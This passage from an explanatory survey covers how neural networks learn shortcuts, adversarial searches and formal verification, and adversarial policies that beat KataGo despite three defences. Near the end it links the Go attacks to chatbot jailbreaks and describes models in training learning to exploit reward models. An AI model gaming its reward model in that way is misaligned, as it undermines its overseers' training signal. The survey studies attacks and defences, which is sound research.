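They conclude that ordinary training gets stuck in a solution that ignores distant digits. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) objects that the digits are far apart because the numbers are written in a single line. If the digit products are arranged in a two-dimensional grid, long multiplication needs only steps between neighbouring cells, and the paper reports that 321 parameters are enough. The two explanations are compatible. In both cases, people who knew how multiplication works supplied what ordinary training had failed to find, as intermediate values in the first case and as a layout in the second.

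### How errors in single steps add up

Small errors add up, as they did in the parity calculation with written-out steps. If each of 100 steps independently has a 99% chance of being correct, and any mistake spoils the result, the probability that the final answer is correct is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To raise that to 99%, the error rate per step must fall to about 0.01%.

The result depends heavily on errors at different steps being independent. If a model gets every step wrong on 1% of problems and makes no mistakes on the rest, its accuracy is 99% both per step and on whole problems. If it instead makes exactly one mistake in every 100-step problem, its accuracy per step is still 99%, but it never gets a final answer right. Errors that come from shortcuts are unlikely to be independent, because they depend on the structure of the input. The adding program that looks at only ten columns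 fails every time on a row of twenty nines plus 1, so running it repeatedly and taking a majority vote would not help.

A mistake also need not make the final answer wrong. In a running parity, for example, a second error cancels the first. If a model finds and corrects nine out of ten of its mistakes, the 37% rises to 90%. But an early mistake can also make later ones more likely. Liu and colleagues cite research in which language models held on to their earlier errors.

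### Longer reasoning and larger models

Many of these failures come from models that have to answer immediately. One reply is that longer reasoning and greater scale replace shortcuts with the real procedure. The automata experiments support the claim about reasoning. When Liu and colleagues trained transformers to write down each state and attend mainly to recent symbols, the models computed parity with perfect accuracy even when the share of ones changed or the strings were longer. The multiplication experiments offer stronger support, because the model kept using the procedure after it stopped writing out the steps.

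The evidence on whether scale helps is mixed. A twelve-layer model did no better than a two-layer model at multiplication, but Bai and colleagues cite a fine-tuned model with two billion parameters that reached 95% accuracy. Larger transformers made fewer flip-flop errors but still made some. Nikankin and colleagues found heuristics in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model as well as in the smaller ones. They also found that heuristics were the main source of Pythia-6.9B's correct answers throughout the period they studied, from 23,000 to 143,000 training steps. However, they tested only immediate answers, so their results do not show how such models calculate when they can write out the steps. Liu and colleagues expect that attention errors can still occur within a single written step.

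Bai and colleagues point out that some recent proprietary models may solve multi-digit multiplication with a tool, such as a calculator, rather than with the network itself. To find out whether the network has learned the procedure, a tester has to switch the tools off and include problems with long chains of carries.

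## Searching for inputs where the model and the function disagree

A tester who suspects that a model mishandles long carries can test sums that contain them. Without a specific suspicion, most testers start with random inputs. If the model's error rate on inputs drawn from D is p, it passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. After n tests without an error, the tester can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below 3/n, which is 3 in 10 million after 10 million tests.

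An error rate just below this bound would mean about 3 × 10³³ wrong sums among the 10⁴⁰ pairs of twenty-digit numbers. More testing doesn't help much, because showing that the error rate is below 10⁻²⁰ would take 3 × 10²⁰ tests, or about 9,500 years at a billion tests per second.

The alternative is to look for errors deliberately, which is an optimization problem:

maximise |h(x) − f(x)| over all x in A,

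where A is the set of allowed inputs. If the outputs are classes, the tester can maximise the model's loss at x instead, which is large when h gives the correct class a low probability.

When f is computable, the tester can confirm an error by comparing h(x) with f(x). This check isn't available for photographs, so the tester changes an image slightly and assumes the change is too small to affect the correct label. Geisler, Sommer and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, point out that a large enough change can turn an image into a meaningless grey square, whereas every valid instance of a mathematical problem has a correct answer.

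When a model takes a single number as input, a computer can test every possible value. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes networks that approximate a function of one variable, and a scan that finds the largest error by testing every 32-bit number from −2 to 3, about 2.15 billion in all. Two inputs over the same range would give 4.6 × 10¹⁸ pairs, which is too many to test, so the search needs guidance about where to look.

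### Following the gradient on two spheres

The gradient of the loss with respect to the input provides such guidance, since it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, tried this on a simple function. Each input is a point in 500-dimensional space that lies on one of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3. The correct output is the sphere the point lies on, which can be found by computing the length of the input vector.

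A ReLU network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million random points, classified 10 million new points from each sphere without error.

The search for errors started from a random point, moved it a small step along the gradient and rescaled it to its original length, repeating these steps up to 1,000 times. On the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error found was 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. Longer searches led to regions where the network misclassified an entire circle around the outer sphere.

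The rescaling keeps every point in the search on its sphere, so the correct answer never changes. D is as likely to produce the final point as any other point on that sphere. The errors found this way lie on the surface that contains the data, whereas several defences against adversarial inputs had assumed that such inputs lie off it.

A simpler network shows how 20 million tests can miss errors this close by. Its hidden units square their inputs, so after a rotation of the coordinates it places a point on the outer sphere exactly when

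α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² > 1.

The network is correct everywhere if every coefficient αᵢ lies between 1/1.3² (about 0.592) and 1. Suppose 499 coefficients are 0.8 and the first is 1.2. At a typical point on the inner sphere, each zᵢ² is about 1/500, so the sum is close to the average coefficient, 0.8, and the network is right. It errs on the inner sphere only where z₁² exceeds one half, and a random point there has a less than 10⁻⁷⁵ chance of meeting that condition. But the slope of the sum along each coordinate is 2αᵢzᵢ, so each step along the gradient increases the size of z₁ relative to the other coordinates. From a typical starting point, following the gradient with a multiplier of 0.01 reaches an error in about 400 steps.

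When Gilmer and colleagues trained this kind of network on a million points, well over half of the coefficients fell outside the correct range (the paper gives 325 of 500 in one place and 394 in another). They estimated the error rate at no more than about 10⁻¹¹. With 50 million points, all the coefficients were correct. They also started training from a network with no errors. The average loss kept falling, but after 1,000 steps the search could find errors, because greater confidence on typical points lowers the training loss and rare mistakes barely raise it.

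*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) argues that a method based on the distances between points gives a nearly perfect classifier for the spheres, even with a modest amount of data. The task itself therefore does not explain the models' errors.

When a model provides no gradient, the search can use random sampling instead. *Sampling Prediction-Matching Examples in Neural Networks* (Booth, Shah and colleagues, 2020) proposes small changes to an input and favours those that bring the model's output closer to a chosen value. It also weights each input by its probability under a known data distribution, so the search tends to stay among plausible inputs. Another option is to train a second model to search, as researchers have done against Go programs.

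### Hard cases with known answers

A search needs the correct answer at every input it visits, which is a problem when f takes a long time to compute. Geisler and colleagues avoid recomputing f by starting from a solved problem and making only changes whose effect on the answer is known.

Their first example is satisfiability, or SAT. The input is a logical formula such as

(v₁ or v₂ or not v₃) and (v₁ or v₃),

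and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes it true. Each bracket is a clause and each entry in a clause is a literal. In the worst case, every known method takes exponential time. But three kinds of change preserve the answer:

- If a known assignment satisfies the formula, the searcher may add or remove literals freely, provided that each clause keeps one literal that the assignment makes true.
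- If no assignment satisfies the formula, removing literals cannot help, because it only makes clauses harder to satisfy. At least one literal per clause has to remain.
- If some group of clauses is already contradictory, the searcher may add, change or remove any of the other clauses.

The formula above is true when v₁ and v₃ are true and v₂ is false. Deleting v₁ from the second clause leaves v₃, so the same assignment still satisfies the formula, and no solver is needed to confirm this.

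Geisler and colleagues applied these changes to NeuroSAT, a 2019 network that predicts whether a formula is satisfiable. A literal is either in a clause or not, so there is no gradient to follow directly. The team therefore let each literal belong to a clause to a degree between 0 and 1, followed the gradient, and used the resulting degrees as probabilities for choosing actual changes. They changed up to 5% of the literals, or added 25% more clauses to unsatisfiable formulas. The table gives NeuroSAT's accuracy.

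| Variables in the formula | Original formulas | Random changes | Changes found by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 40 | 89.1% | 86.4% | 50.0% |
| 50 to 100 | 81.1% | 78.6% | 39.4% |

Random changes of the same kind lowered accuracy only slightly, so the low accuracy in the last column comes from the search. NeuroSAT misclassified more than half of the satisfiable formulas after the search changed just 0.2% of their literals. It was harder to mislead about unsatisfiable formulas, perhaps because it tends to answer "unsatisfiable" unless it finds a solution.

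The second example is the travelling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Suppose the shortest trip is known and passes directly from P to Q. Inserting a new city Z between two cities A and B adds a detour of

d(A, Z) + d(Z, B) − d(A, B).

If this detour is smaller for P and Q than for any other pair of cities, the new shortest trip is the old one with Z inserted between P and Q. Removing Z from any trip through all the cities leaves a trip through the original cities, which is at least as long as the old shortest trip. The detour through Z between its two neighbours is also at least as long as the detour between P and Q, so no trip through all the cities is shorter than the proposed one.

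For four cities at the corners of a square with sides of 1, the shortest trip has length 4. Adding a fifth city 0.1 outside the middle of one side lengthens the trip by about 0.02 if the city is visited between the two corners of that side, and by at least 0.3 if it is visited between any other two corners. The new shortest trip therefore has length of about 4.02.

Geisler and colleagues used the search to add five cities to traveling salesman problems. One network was trained to output whether a trip below a given length exists. For most of the problems where one did exist, the search got the network to output "no". Another network output the trip itself. With five added cities, its trips were on average more than 2% longer than the shortest possible trip. That is comparable to the 2.3% error, on ordinary problems, of a simple rule that inserts the farthest remaining city first.

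These labels are only as accurate as the starting solution, and the starting trips were close to optimal, not exactly optimal. The method can also test only problems that the permitted changes can produce from solved ones. But these problems are enough to prove a model wrong, and each failure comes with its correct answer, so developers can add it to the training data.

### Splitting a network into linear cases

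A search that finds no errors doesn't prove that there are none. For ReLU networks a proof is possible in principle, because each unit is either on or off and the network is affine once every unit's state is fixed. A verifier can go through the combinations of states and find the largest error in each.

A network with two units is small enough to verify by hand. Let it take two digits, a and b, and compute the carry, which is 1 if a + b is at least 10 and 0 otherwise. Write s for a + b and suppose that training has produced

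h = max(0, s − 9) − 0.93·max(0, s − 10),

with the output rounded to the nearest whole number. With a weight of 1 in place of 0.93, the network would be exact. The verifier treats s as any real number from 0 to 18.

| First unit | Second unit | Range of s | Output before rounding | Largest error at a whole number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 to 9 | 0 | 0 |
| on | off | 9 to 10 | s − 9 | 0 |
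| on | on | 10 to 18 | 0.07s + 0.3 | 0.56, at s = 18 |
| off | on | none | | |

The last case is impossible, since s can't be below 9 and above 10 at once. In the third case, the output at s = 18 is 1.56, which rounds to 2. So the network gets the carry wrong for 9 + 9 and right for the other 99 pairs of digits. If the weight were 0.94, the largest error would be 0.48, and we could use the same table to prove that the network computes every carry correctly.

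With 300 units there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, so practical verifiers split the problem into cases only where they must. They first compute bounds for the whole input range. Here the first unit's output lies between 0 and 9 and the second's between 0 and 8, so h lies between −7.44 and 9. This bound is correct but too loose to be useful, because it includes the impossible case where the second unit is at 8 while the first is at 0. The verifier therefore splits on whether a unit is on or off. When both are on, combining their formulas gives exactly h = 0.07s + 0.3. The verifier stops splitting wherever the bounds are tight enough. This procedure is called branch and bound.

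If the target is nonlinear, the verifier must also bound f within each region. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (2025) does this to prove that a network imitating known equations of motion stays within ε of them throughout a region. The training loss includes the largest error in each batch as well as the average, because the proof must bound the largest error.

### The aircraft-advisory networks

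The best-known case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers computed the correct advice and stored it in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, a size that was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. They then replaced the table with 45 trained networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU units and takes the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds as inputs. It scores five possible instructions: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict", which means no turn.

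An earlier certification method tested 1.5 million simulated encounters, but it could not rule out errors between the simulated points. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out to prove properties for whole ranges of inputs. Their algorithm temporarily lets a unit's output disagree with its input, then repairs these mismatches one at a time. Only if five repairs fail to settle a unit does it split the problem into two cases, one with the unit on and one with it off. Splitting on about a tenth of the units often determined all the others.

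A verification algorithm proved that 42 collision-avoidance networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. It also checked that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. It proved this for 41 networks in about 110 hours but ran out of time on the other four. In a third test, a network that had just advised a weak left turn, with a large vertical separation, was supposed to repeat that advice or advise "clear of conflict". After 11 hours the algorithm found an input where the network did neither and disagreed with the table it approximates. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

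These proofs were impressive for their time, but they cover only properties people thought to write down, and none shows that a network agrees with the table everywhere. Katz and colleagues also used floating-point arithmetic for speed, and they acknowledge that rounding errors mean their results are not strictly guaranteed.

These searches can take a long time because deciding whether any input makes a ReLU network produce a given output is NP-complete, and nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. A network can encode a SAT formula, with one small group of units for each clause, so that some input produces the given output exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

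### Verifiers in 2025 and 2026

Since 2020, research groups have compared their verifiers in an annual competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, gave the tools 116 seconds for each of 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks, some of which had originally taken days. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines branch and bound with a fast method of calculating bounds on graphics processors. It settled 2,575 questions in the main part of the competition, 1,493 with proofs and 1,082 with counterexamples. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a similar contest over scale and speed.

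The networks set as problems in the 2025 competition, whether or not the problems were solved, ranged from a few hundred parameters to 138 million. Even the largest is about 500 times smaller than the 70-billion-parameter Llama model whose arithmetic Nikankin and colleagues studied. Size alone is also a poor measure of difficulty, because much depends on how many inputs may vary and by how much. Some networks with more than 60 million parameters had only two or five varying inputs, while the problems for the largest network allowed changes to anything from a single pixel to the whole image. In a test of image transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters, all 3,072 inputs could vary, but each by at most 1/255 of its range. Most of the image problems test only whether the label stays constant near one picture, not whether it is correct everywhere.

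Some verification questions compare a network with a known function. For instance, a learned index is a network that predicts where a record is stored in a database. The true position of every record is known, so the verifier can try to prove that the prediction is never off by more than a fixed amount. A benchmark on electrical grids adds a second part to the network that calculates how far a predicted solution violates the physical constraints. The verifier then only has to bound that violation, without solving the original problem.

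Small rounding differences between machines can determine whether an input counts as a counterexample. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that broke the required property on one kind of hardware but not on another, so they scored the competition twice, once strictly and once with a tolerance of one millionth. Such differences would not remove the carry network's mistake on 9 + 9, since 1.56 is well above the rounding threshold of 1.5.

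### When a search finds nothing

When Gilmer and colleagues reduced the number of dimensions below 100, the gradient search on the spheres found no errors. They note that this does not prove that no errors exist. The search started from 100 random points, so by the same argument as for random tests, it would succeed from less than about 3% of possible starting points, with 95% confidence. This bound applies only to this particular search and does not limit the size of the error region any further than random testing already does.

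A gradient search needs the loss to rise gradually as inputs approach an error. If a model adds every pair of numbers correctly except 357 + 648, and its outputs for neighbouring sums show no sign of the error, the gradient can't guide the search to it. Rounded outputs cause a similar problem because they stay constant under small input changes, so their gradient is zero. The tester has to search using the values before rounding.

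The 2025 competition included a test made of such cases. Its designers built networks with errors that are hard to find by gradient search, so any verifier that reported a proof that one of these networks was safe was probably faulty. Another entrant, SobolBox, samples inputs evenly, refines the most extreme results and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". Under strict scoring, the organisers judged 55 of its results incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. The number rose to 437 when they accepted counterexamples within a tolerance of one millionth. α,β-CROWN had no such results under either rule.

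## How superhuman Go programs misjudge simple positions

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, searched for errors in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, by training a model to play against it. The model won more than 97% of its games while KataGo was playing at a strength far beyond any human player, although a novice could beat the model. It won by steering KataGo into positions that a person can read but KataGo misjudged.

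### A definite value that nobody can compute

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. When a player fills a group's last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. Two passes in a row end the game, and the player who controls more of the board wins. White gets extra points for moving second (6.5 in the matches below), and the half point rules out draws. A "superko" rule forbids moves that recreate an earlier board position, so no game can continue forever.

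Every position s therefore has a value for the player to move. At the end of the game, the score determines it. Before that,

v(s) = win if some legal move leaves the opponent in a losing position, and loss otherwise.

Here s includes the earlier boards, because superko makes the legal moves depend on them.

The rule defines v completely, but the board has about 10¹⁷² possible positions. Even evaluations on a 9-by-9 board remain unsettled. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) reports that the main lines stayed stable in the latest analysis, but the ratings of some other moves changed considerably. For n-by-n boards, *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History is Complete* (2026) places finding the winner among the hardest problems solvable with an exponential amount of memory, if a compact circuit describes the game's history. That result is about boards of growing size, so it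 doesn't determine how hard the 19-by-19 board is.

Some positions are much easier to judge because a person only has to count. Suppose a black group and a white group have trapped each other, share no liberties and have no eyes (enclosed empty points that the opponent can't simply fill). The players then fill each other's liberties, one per turn. If Black moves first, Black wins this race exactly when the black group has at least as many liberties as the white one. Counting is enough even with 22 liberties each, when the race takes 43 moves to play out. If the losing group is big enough, the count also determines who wins the game.

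### KataGo's network and search

KataGo's neural network has two main outputs, a policy that gives a probability for each possible next move and a value that estimates the chance of winning. KataGo learned both from about 57 million games against itself. Training adjusted the policy towards the moves that a search selected and the value towards the results of the games. The value therefore approximates how games between copies of KataGo end, which matches v only where those copies play well.

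To choose a move, KataGo searches a tree of possible continuations. Each "visit" follows one path down the tree and adds a new position, which the network evaluates. On its own turns, the search follows the move c with the highest

V(c) + α·P(c)·√N / (1 + n(c)),

where V(c) is the average value found after c so far, P(c) is the policy's probability for c, n(c) is the number of visits to c, N is the number of visits to all the moves available at that point, and α is a constant. KataGo then tends to play the move with the most visits.

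The search can take a long time to try a move to which the policy gives a very low probability. Suppose α is 1, the favourite move has a probability of 0.9 and an average value of 0.95, and the only move that saves the game has a probability of 0.001 and a provisional value of 0.5. The search then first tries the saving move after about 200,000 visits. Even then, it may reject the move if the network also misjudges the positions that follow.

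Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays at the level of a weak professional without search and becomes superhuman at about 128 visits per move.

### Training the opponent

The team could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights. Their model, the adversary, started from random weights and played against fixed copies of KataGo, learning only from its own turns. In its tree search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It first faced early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones whenever it won often enough.

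The first adversary was trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. It built a small territory in one corner and left stray stones in the large area that KataGo controlled. KataGo passed, the adversary passed too, and the game ended with the adversary ahead on points.

The adversary's lead came from the scoring rules. Human players agree at the end which stones are dead and remove them, and KataGo would have won under that convention. The matches used a variant of the Tromp–Taylor rules, a simple rule set for computer Go. This variant automatically removes dead stones only inside territory that stays safe even if its owner always passes. Other dead stones remain on the board, and an empty area that touches both colours counts for neither player. *How to Beat Superhuman AIs* (2023) reports that some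 Go players dismissed the first draft of the research because it seemed to depend on quirks of one rule set.

Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo had trained under these rules more than under any others, received the rules as an input, and had its options for human-style play switched off. This answers the objection, because a position's value depends on the rules in force, and KataGo misjudged that value under the rules it was using. It passed and lost in 247 of 250 sampled games. After its last move, it estimated its chance of winning at over 99.5% and its lead at 134.5 points on average, although it was one move away from losing by about 86 points.

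But this weakness was easy to remove. The attack stopped working once KataGo used 32 visits per move, and KataGo won all 1,000 test games when given a hand-written rule against early passing. The rule caused a rarer mistake, though. In some positions, both players should pass because whoever moves next in a shared area loses stones there, but the patched program had to move.

### Capturing a ring of stones

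The researchers then trained a second adversary against the patched program, using about 14% of KataGo's training compute. It learned what they call the cyclic attack. The adversary builds a small group that KataGo surrounds, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring and fills its liberties. KataGo could often save the ring by connecting it to safety or capturing some of the surrounding stones, but it plays elsewhere until it is too late.

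| KataGo's visits per move | Version | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | patched | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | original | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | original | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | original | 50 | 72% |

The adversary used 600 visits per move throughout. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The last two win rates are each based on only 50 games, so they are uncertain by more than ten percentage points.

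During most of a typical lost game, KataGo put its chance of winning above 99%, and that estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture. A Go expert on the team examined ten lost games at the last point where KataGo could still have won. With 500,000 visits instead of the original 1,600, KataGo found a winning move in eight of them. The adversary's traps were longer against stronger search. KataGo's last chance to win came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture in games with 1,600 visits and 8.4 moves before it in games with ten million. KataGo still chose a losing move with a billion visits in five positions from games it had lost with a million.

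The team also compared the network's internal activity on two boards that were identical except for one stone, which completed the ring. The activity was similar up to layer 25, then differed strongly in a few places in layer 26. A later version of KataGo, trained on ring positions, differed from the original in much the same places. This suggests where in the network the misjudgement arises, but not which calculation goes wrong.

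### Other programs and human players

Without further training, the adversary won only 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. David Wu, KataGo's developer, has suggested that these rates are low because an adversary that has memorised KataGo's habits can fail when another program plays slightly differently. In his account, the programs misjudge the same final positions, but earlier in the game they choose differently among moves that look almost equally good.

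People transferred the attack to other programs much better than the adversary did. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, studied the adversary's games and then won 14 of 15 against the top KataGo bot on a public Go server. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move, and other players have since used rings to beat several more programs. The adversary ranked only at novice level on the same server, so its wins don't come from generally better play.

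Scientific American quotes Wu as calling strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

### Three defences

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways to remove the weakness. They wanted a program that doesn't make blunders a human would avoid and that takes a great deal of computing power to exploit.

KataGo's developers introduced the first defence in December 2022, when they began starting a small share of its training games from hand-built ring positions. The share was 0.08% at first and later a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but further training of the adversary restored the attack in slightly altered forms. These worked even against a network from May 2024 that had trained on examples of the newer attacks. Tseng and colleagues report a 92% win rate for an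 attack that used 8% of the defended network's compute, but don't state KataGo's search budget for that figure. An adversary that used 6% found the quite different "gift" attack, discussed below.

For the second defence, the team ran nine rounds of training. In each round they retrained KataGo, with 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, then trained the adversary to beat the new version. The final program lost only a few percent of its games to the adversaries it had trained against. The ninth adversary, trained after the final program, could still beat it, using 26% as much total compute as the program. Another adversary, from outside the nine rounds, needed less than 5% as much compute as the program to beat it. This adversary also learned to capture rings, while leaving many of its own stones in "atari", one move from capture.

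The third defence used a different type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, whose layers combine information from neighbouring points, so a large ring might be hard to recognise as a whole. A vision transformer can compare distant points directly. The team trained one from scratch through self-play and estimated that it reached top human level at 32,768 visits per move. The original, unmodified adversary won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits, and a retrained adversary won most games even at 65,536.

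| Defence | Attack | KataGo-style program's visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built positions, December 2023 | gift | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-built positions, December 2023 | cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-built positions, May 2024 | cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | atari | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | atari | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

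The defences did make attacks harder. At 4,096 visits, the atari attack almost stopped working, whereas the original adversary had beaten the undefended program in 97% of games. The compute percentages can also mislead, because they compare an attack with all the training behind the defended network, including KataGo's original training. Within the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much compute as training the defenders, so repairing a known weakness took far less compute than finding the next one.

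The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024. KataGo added more networks in 2025, including one for very large boards, and now supports transformers. The tests do not show whether these newer networks still lose to rings, but the vision transformer's results give no reason to expect that changing the architecture alone would help.

### Why rings are hard to learn

Wu gave an early explanation in the discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. A network can judge most groups by passing information between neighbouring stones, but large rings probably need a more complicated procedure. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, are very common and easy to recognise within a few layers. Large rings that are not already safe probably occur in fewer than one in a thousand games, too rarely to make the extra procedure worth learning.

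A local procedure for counting liberties could fail when stones form a ring. Suppose each stone adds its own liberties to the total it receives from the previous stone and passes on the sum. Along a line of stones with three liberties, the last stone gets the correct total of three. Around a ring, the total returns to the first stone and the same liberties are counted again, giving six, nine and so on. A group close to capture would look safe. Nobody has shown that KataGo's network makes this particular mistake.

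Tseng and colleagues take their transformer result as evidence that the convolutional network isn't the cause, though they don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better. The rarity of rings remains a plausible cause, since a program that plays only against itself rarely explores them.

Wu later emphasised how much rings vary: they differ in size, eyes, liberties, the state of the group inside and whether they are racing against another group outside. Seven such features with three possibilities each would give 2,187 kinds. Ordinary capturing races are just as varied, but self-play produces plenty of them. What programs learn from these races does not carry over well enough to rings, so they still misjudge many kinds of ring, including some that people find easy.

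This would explain why nine rounds of repair were not enough. Once an adversary can win by exploiting one weakness, training does not push it to find another, so each round reveals only one or two kinds of ring. The nine adversaries varied the size and position of the ring and the shape of the group inside. These differences hardly matter to a human player, but the retrained networks did not generalise smoothly from one variation to another.

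### A rule that almost never matters

In the gift attack, KataGo plays a stone next to one of its own, and the adversary captures both. KataGo could normally capture one stone in return, but here that would recreate the board from before KataGo played its stone, which the superko rule forbids. One of the adversary's dead groups therefore survives, which severely damages KataGo's position.

This failure is odd, because one of the network's inputs marks moves that superko forbids, and the gift would not help KataGo even without that rule. Wu found that the network's outputs in these positions did not change when he switched between versions of the superko rule. He suspects that the network has overgeneralised. In nearly every position the version of the rule makes no difference, and similar shapes occur fairly often in ordinary games, where the gift is harmless. Training has therefore done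 little to teach the network that one order of moves reverses the result.

The two attacks exploit different gaps in the training data. Large rings are rare there, whereas the gift shape is common but the rule rarely affects it. The gift attack also takes only two or three moves, so the error it exploits is easier to correct with more search than the misjudgement of rings.

### One game or a general weakness

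Adam Gleave, who managed the project, said that before the results came out, about half the people he spoke to thought such a weakness was extremely unlikely, and the other half thought it was too obvious to be worth demonstrating. People still disagree about what the weakness means beyond Go.

Some people regard this weakness as a curiosity of Go. They think the programs missed one unusual pattern, perhaps because they use convolutional networks, and that more training will fix it. The transformer experiment is strong evidence against the convolutional explanation. More training might still work, because well under 1% of KataGo's training games have been devoted to such positions. Wang and colleagues consider it plausible that much more training of this kind would make attacks impractical, and Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program.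 Neither team has shown how large that collection would have to be.

Others see these failures as evidence about learned systems in general. Go should have been a favourable case for defenders, since the programs far surpass people on average, the attacker can only make legal moves, and the defenders knew which attack to expect. Gleave argued that if the problem has no solution in Go, there is little near-term prospect of fixing jailbreaks, the prompts that get chatbots to ignore their safety training. This warning is reasonable but goes beyond the evidence, because all the programs in these tests learned by the same basic method, self-play combined with tree search. Wang and colleagues say that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and they suggest trying training against a varied population of opponents.

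A more specific disagreement concerns reward models, which learn to predict human ratings and then score another model's outputs while that model trains. The model in training can learn to produce outputs that the reward model overrates, just as the adversary learned to exploit KataGo. One response is that this only means training needs more data, because the error disappears once people rate the new outputs and the developers update the reward model. Gleave largely accepts this for the simple case, where at worst the process keeps moving from one exploit to the next. But he thinks the amount of extra data needed could grow exponentially with the difficulty of the task, and he points out that the remedy fails when people cannot judge the outputs.

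The nine rounds of attack and repair in Go resemble this process, but they had an important advantage because the correct result of every game could be computed automatically from the rules. The program was still exploitable after nine rounds, which are too few to show whether the process would end after, say, twenty rounds or never end. If Wu is right about the variety of rings, the answer depends on how many kinds of ring a network learns to handle from each kind it sees, and in these experiments it learned few.

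## The cost of being correct near every input

KataGo's attackers could play any legal move. Learning theorists usually study a more restricted attacker, who receives an input x drawn from D and may change at most r of its bits. A robust model has to be correct on x and on every input the attacker can reach from it. Average accuracy is a poor measure of this robustness, and in some cases no realistic amount of data or computing power is enough to make a model robust.

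### Two definitions of robustness

Researchers define the attacker's success in two ways. Under exact-in-the-ball robustness, the measure applied earlier to the adding machine, the attacker looks for an input z within r changes of x on which the model h differs from the target function f. Under constant-in-the-ball robustness, the attacker looks for a z on which h differs from the correct output at the original x. The model's risk is the attacker's chance of success:

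exact-in-the-ball risk = Pr_{x∼D}[h(z) ≠ f(z) for some z in B(x, r)]

constant-in-the-ball risk = Pr_{x∼D}[h(z) ≠ f(x) for some z in B(x, r)]

The majority function on five bits outputs 1 for the input 11100. Flipping the first bit gives 01100, where the correct output is 0. A perfect model changes its output too, so with r = 1 it passes the exact test at 11100 and fails the constant one. To pass the constant test, a model has to output 1 on 01100, 10100 and 11000, and all three answers are wrong.

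Of the 32 possible inputs, 20 have two or three ones, so flipping one bit can change the answer. If D is uniform, the perfect model has a constant-in-the-ball risk of 62.5%. A model that always outputs 0 has a lower risk, 50%, because it fails only where the majority is 1. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, 2023) proves that the same reversal occurs for monotone conjunctions, which output 1 exactly when every bit in some fixed set is 1. For parity, flipping any relevant bit changes the answer, so the perfect model's risk is 100%.

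The constant definition is popular because a tester needs to know only the label of x. It suits photographs of boats and dogs, where no small change turns one into the other. Gourdeau points out that it suits handwritten digits less well, since a few extra strokes can turn a three into an eight.

The constant definition can also make a model look safer than it is. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, tested the standard algorithm for learning monotone conjunctions. The algorithm starts with the conjunction of all the bits and drops a bit whenever it is 0 in an example whose output is 1. On strings of 100 random bits, a target with 20 relevant bits outputs 1 about one time in a million. After some 7,200 examples, usually none has had an output of 1, so the model still requires all 100 bits to be 1. An attacker has to turn about 50 zeros into ones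 to change the model's output, so the model looks very stable by the constant definition. But turning the zeros among the 20 relevant bits into ones takes only about ten flips, and it changes the correct answer to 1 while the model still outputs 0. Diochnos and colleagues therefore recommend the exact definition, and most of the theorems below use it.

### Why a small error region is close to most inputs

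Suppose D is uniform over strings of 10,000 bits and a model is wrong on 1% of them. Then at least half of all strings are within about 116 bit flips of a string the model gets wrong, whatever the model and the target are.

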